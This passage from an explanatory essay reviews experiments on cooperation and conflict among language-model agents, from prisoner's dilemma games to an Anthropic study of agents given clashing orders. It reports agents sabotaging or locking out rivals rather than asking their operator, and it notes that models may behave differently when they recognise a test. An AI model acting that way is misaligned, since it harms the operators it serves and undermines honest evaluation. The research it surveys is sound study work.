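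An operator that had given three contradictory orders by mistake would want the agents to stop and ask, so sabotage would harm the operator they were meant to serve. Anthropic found that every model it tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents realised that their rivals were only following different orders. This suggests that the conflict came at least as much from misunderstanding, which information can clear up, as from greed.

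The models also behaved differently under the same instructions. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A truce doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because agents that can retaliate for four hours have a reason to keep the peace. Incompatible instructions, made worse by the agents' mistaken beliefs about one another, still seem the best explanation for the conflict. Anthropic could test this by scripting one agent to stand down or to attack, and recording whose language survives in each case.

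### Are more prisoner's dilemma experiments worth running?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of how agents will behave in the world. The games are too simple, and in more complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models react to details of wording that have nothing to do with the payoffs, and the classic games are probably in their training data. Models may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing goals, which could give false reassurance. They may also act differently when they recognise a test.

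Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, tested three early chatbots on four games, each described in five contexts, such as a business meeting or a chat between friends, and ran every combination 300 times. For GPT-3.5, the context mattered more than the game. It mostly defected even in Harmony, where defecting always lowered its own score. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs, but treated the prisoner's dilemma like chicken and the stag hunt like Harmony. In the terms used here, it responded to greed and ignored fear. All three models cooperated more when the other player was a friend. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), which reconstructs published results instead of running new trials, estimates that a friendly setting raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business one.

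Lorè and Heydari note that people also react to how an experimenter describes a game. This is sometimes reasonable. The word "friend", for example, can suggest that the players will meet again, and so that there are future payoffs the table leaves out. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports an effect that has no such justification. Multiplying every payoff by the same number substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, even though it leaves the incentives unchanged. Some models moved in opposite directions, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, adding 3 or 7 points whenever the other player cooperated, which leaves greed and fear unchanged, made little difference, but describing the players as "different" instead of "similar" reduced cooperation.

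The main defence of these experiments is that a controlled game can isolate the effect of a rule. If the same models play the same game with and without contracts, as in *CoopEval*, the difference is evidence about the effect of contracts, even if neither cooperation rate would hold elsewhere. This is a good argument, but the experimenter has to describe the new rule to the models, so the wording changes too. Wording can change the results by itself, as it did when the meaningless similarity scores led many models to cooperate. A sound experiment therefore needs a control in which the prompt changes but the incentives don't. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a check, which keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the agents' personas, the wording of the rules and the format of their memory.

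Newer experiments answer some of Tilli's objections better than others. Weak goal pursuit is much less of a problem than it was. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol switched from never helping to always helping almost exactly where helping became advantageous. OpenSocialJax partly answers the objections about simplicity and training data. In each game, it draws its hidden rules from more than 57 million possible sets, so agents have to discover which actions are rewarded. When one Claude Opus 5.5 agent played OpenHarvest with four other models, it learned the sucker payoff from experience and stopped leaving apples to grow back, noting that "apples held back mostly go to others".

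Disguising a classic game is a weaker safeguard. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game and has the models choose between blue and yellow, but it uses a standard set of payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0). *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turns noughts and crosses into a game of picking numbers that add up to 15, but acknowledges that a model that recognises the original game may still be relying on memory.

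Sensitivity to wording remains a serious problem for reporting how cooperative a model is, but less so for measuring payoffs. If an operator scripts the agents on a server and counts the changes that get through, the counts don't depend on how anyone describes the game.

These experiments do least to answer the objection that agents may know they are being tested. A grid of coloured apples looks as much like a test as a payoff table does. Records of agents doing real work, such as those from Harvard's computing cluster, largely avoid this problem, but they seldom show what an agent would have gained by acting differently.

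Tilli proposes measuring properties of agents instead, such as how heavily they discount the future, whether they keep promises when breaking them would benefit them more, and how easily others can exploit them. She would still use games to check whether those properties predict what happens when agents meet. Combining the two is sensible, but it leaves out the payoffs. A patient agent that always keeps its promises may still flood the test server if it has made no promise and will never meet the other agent again.
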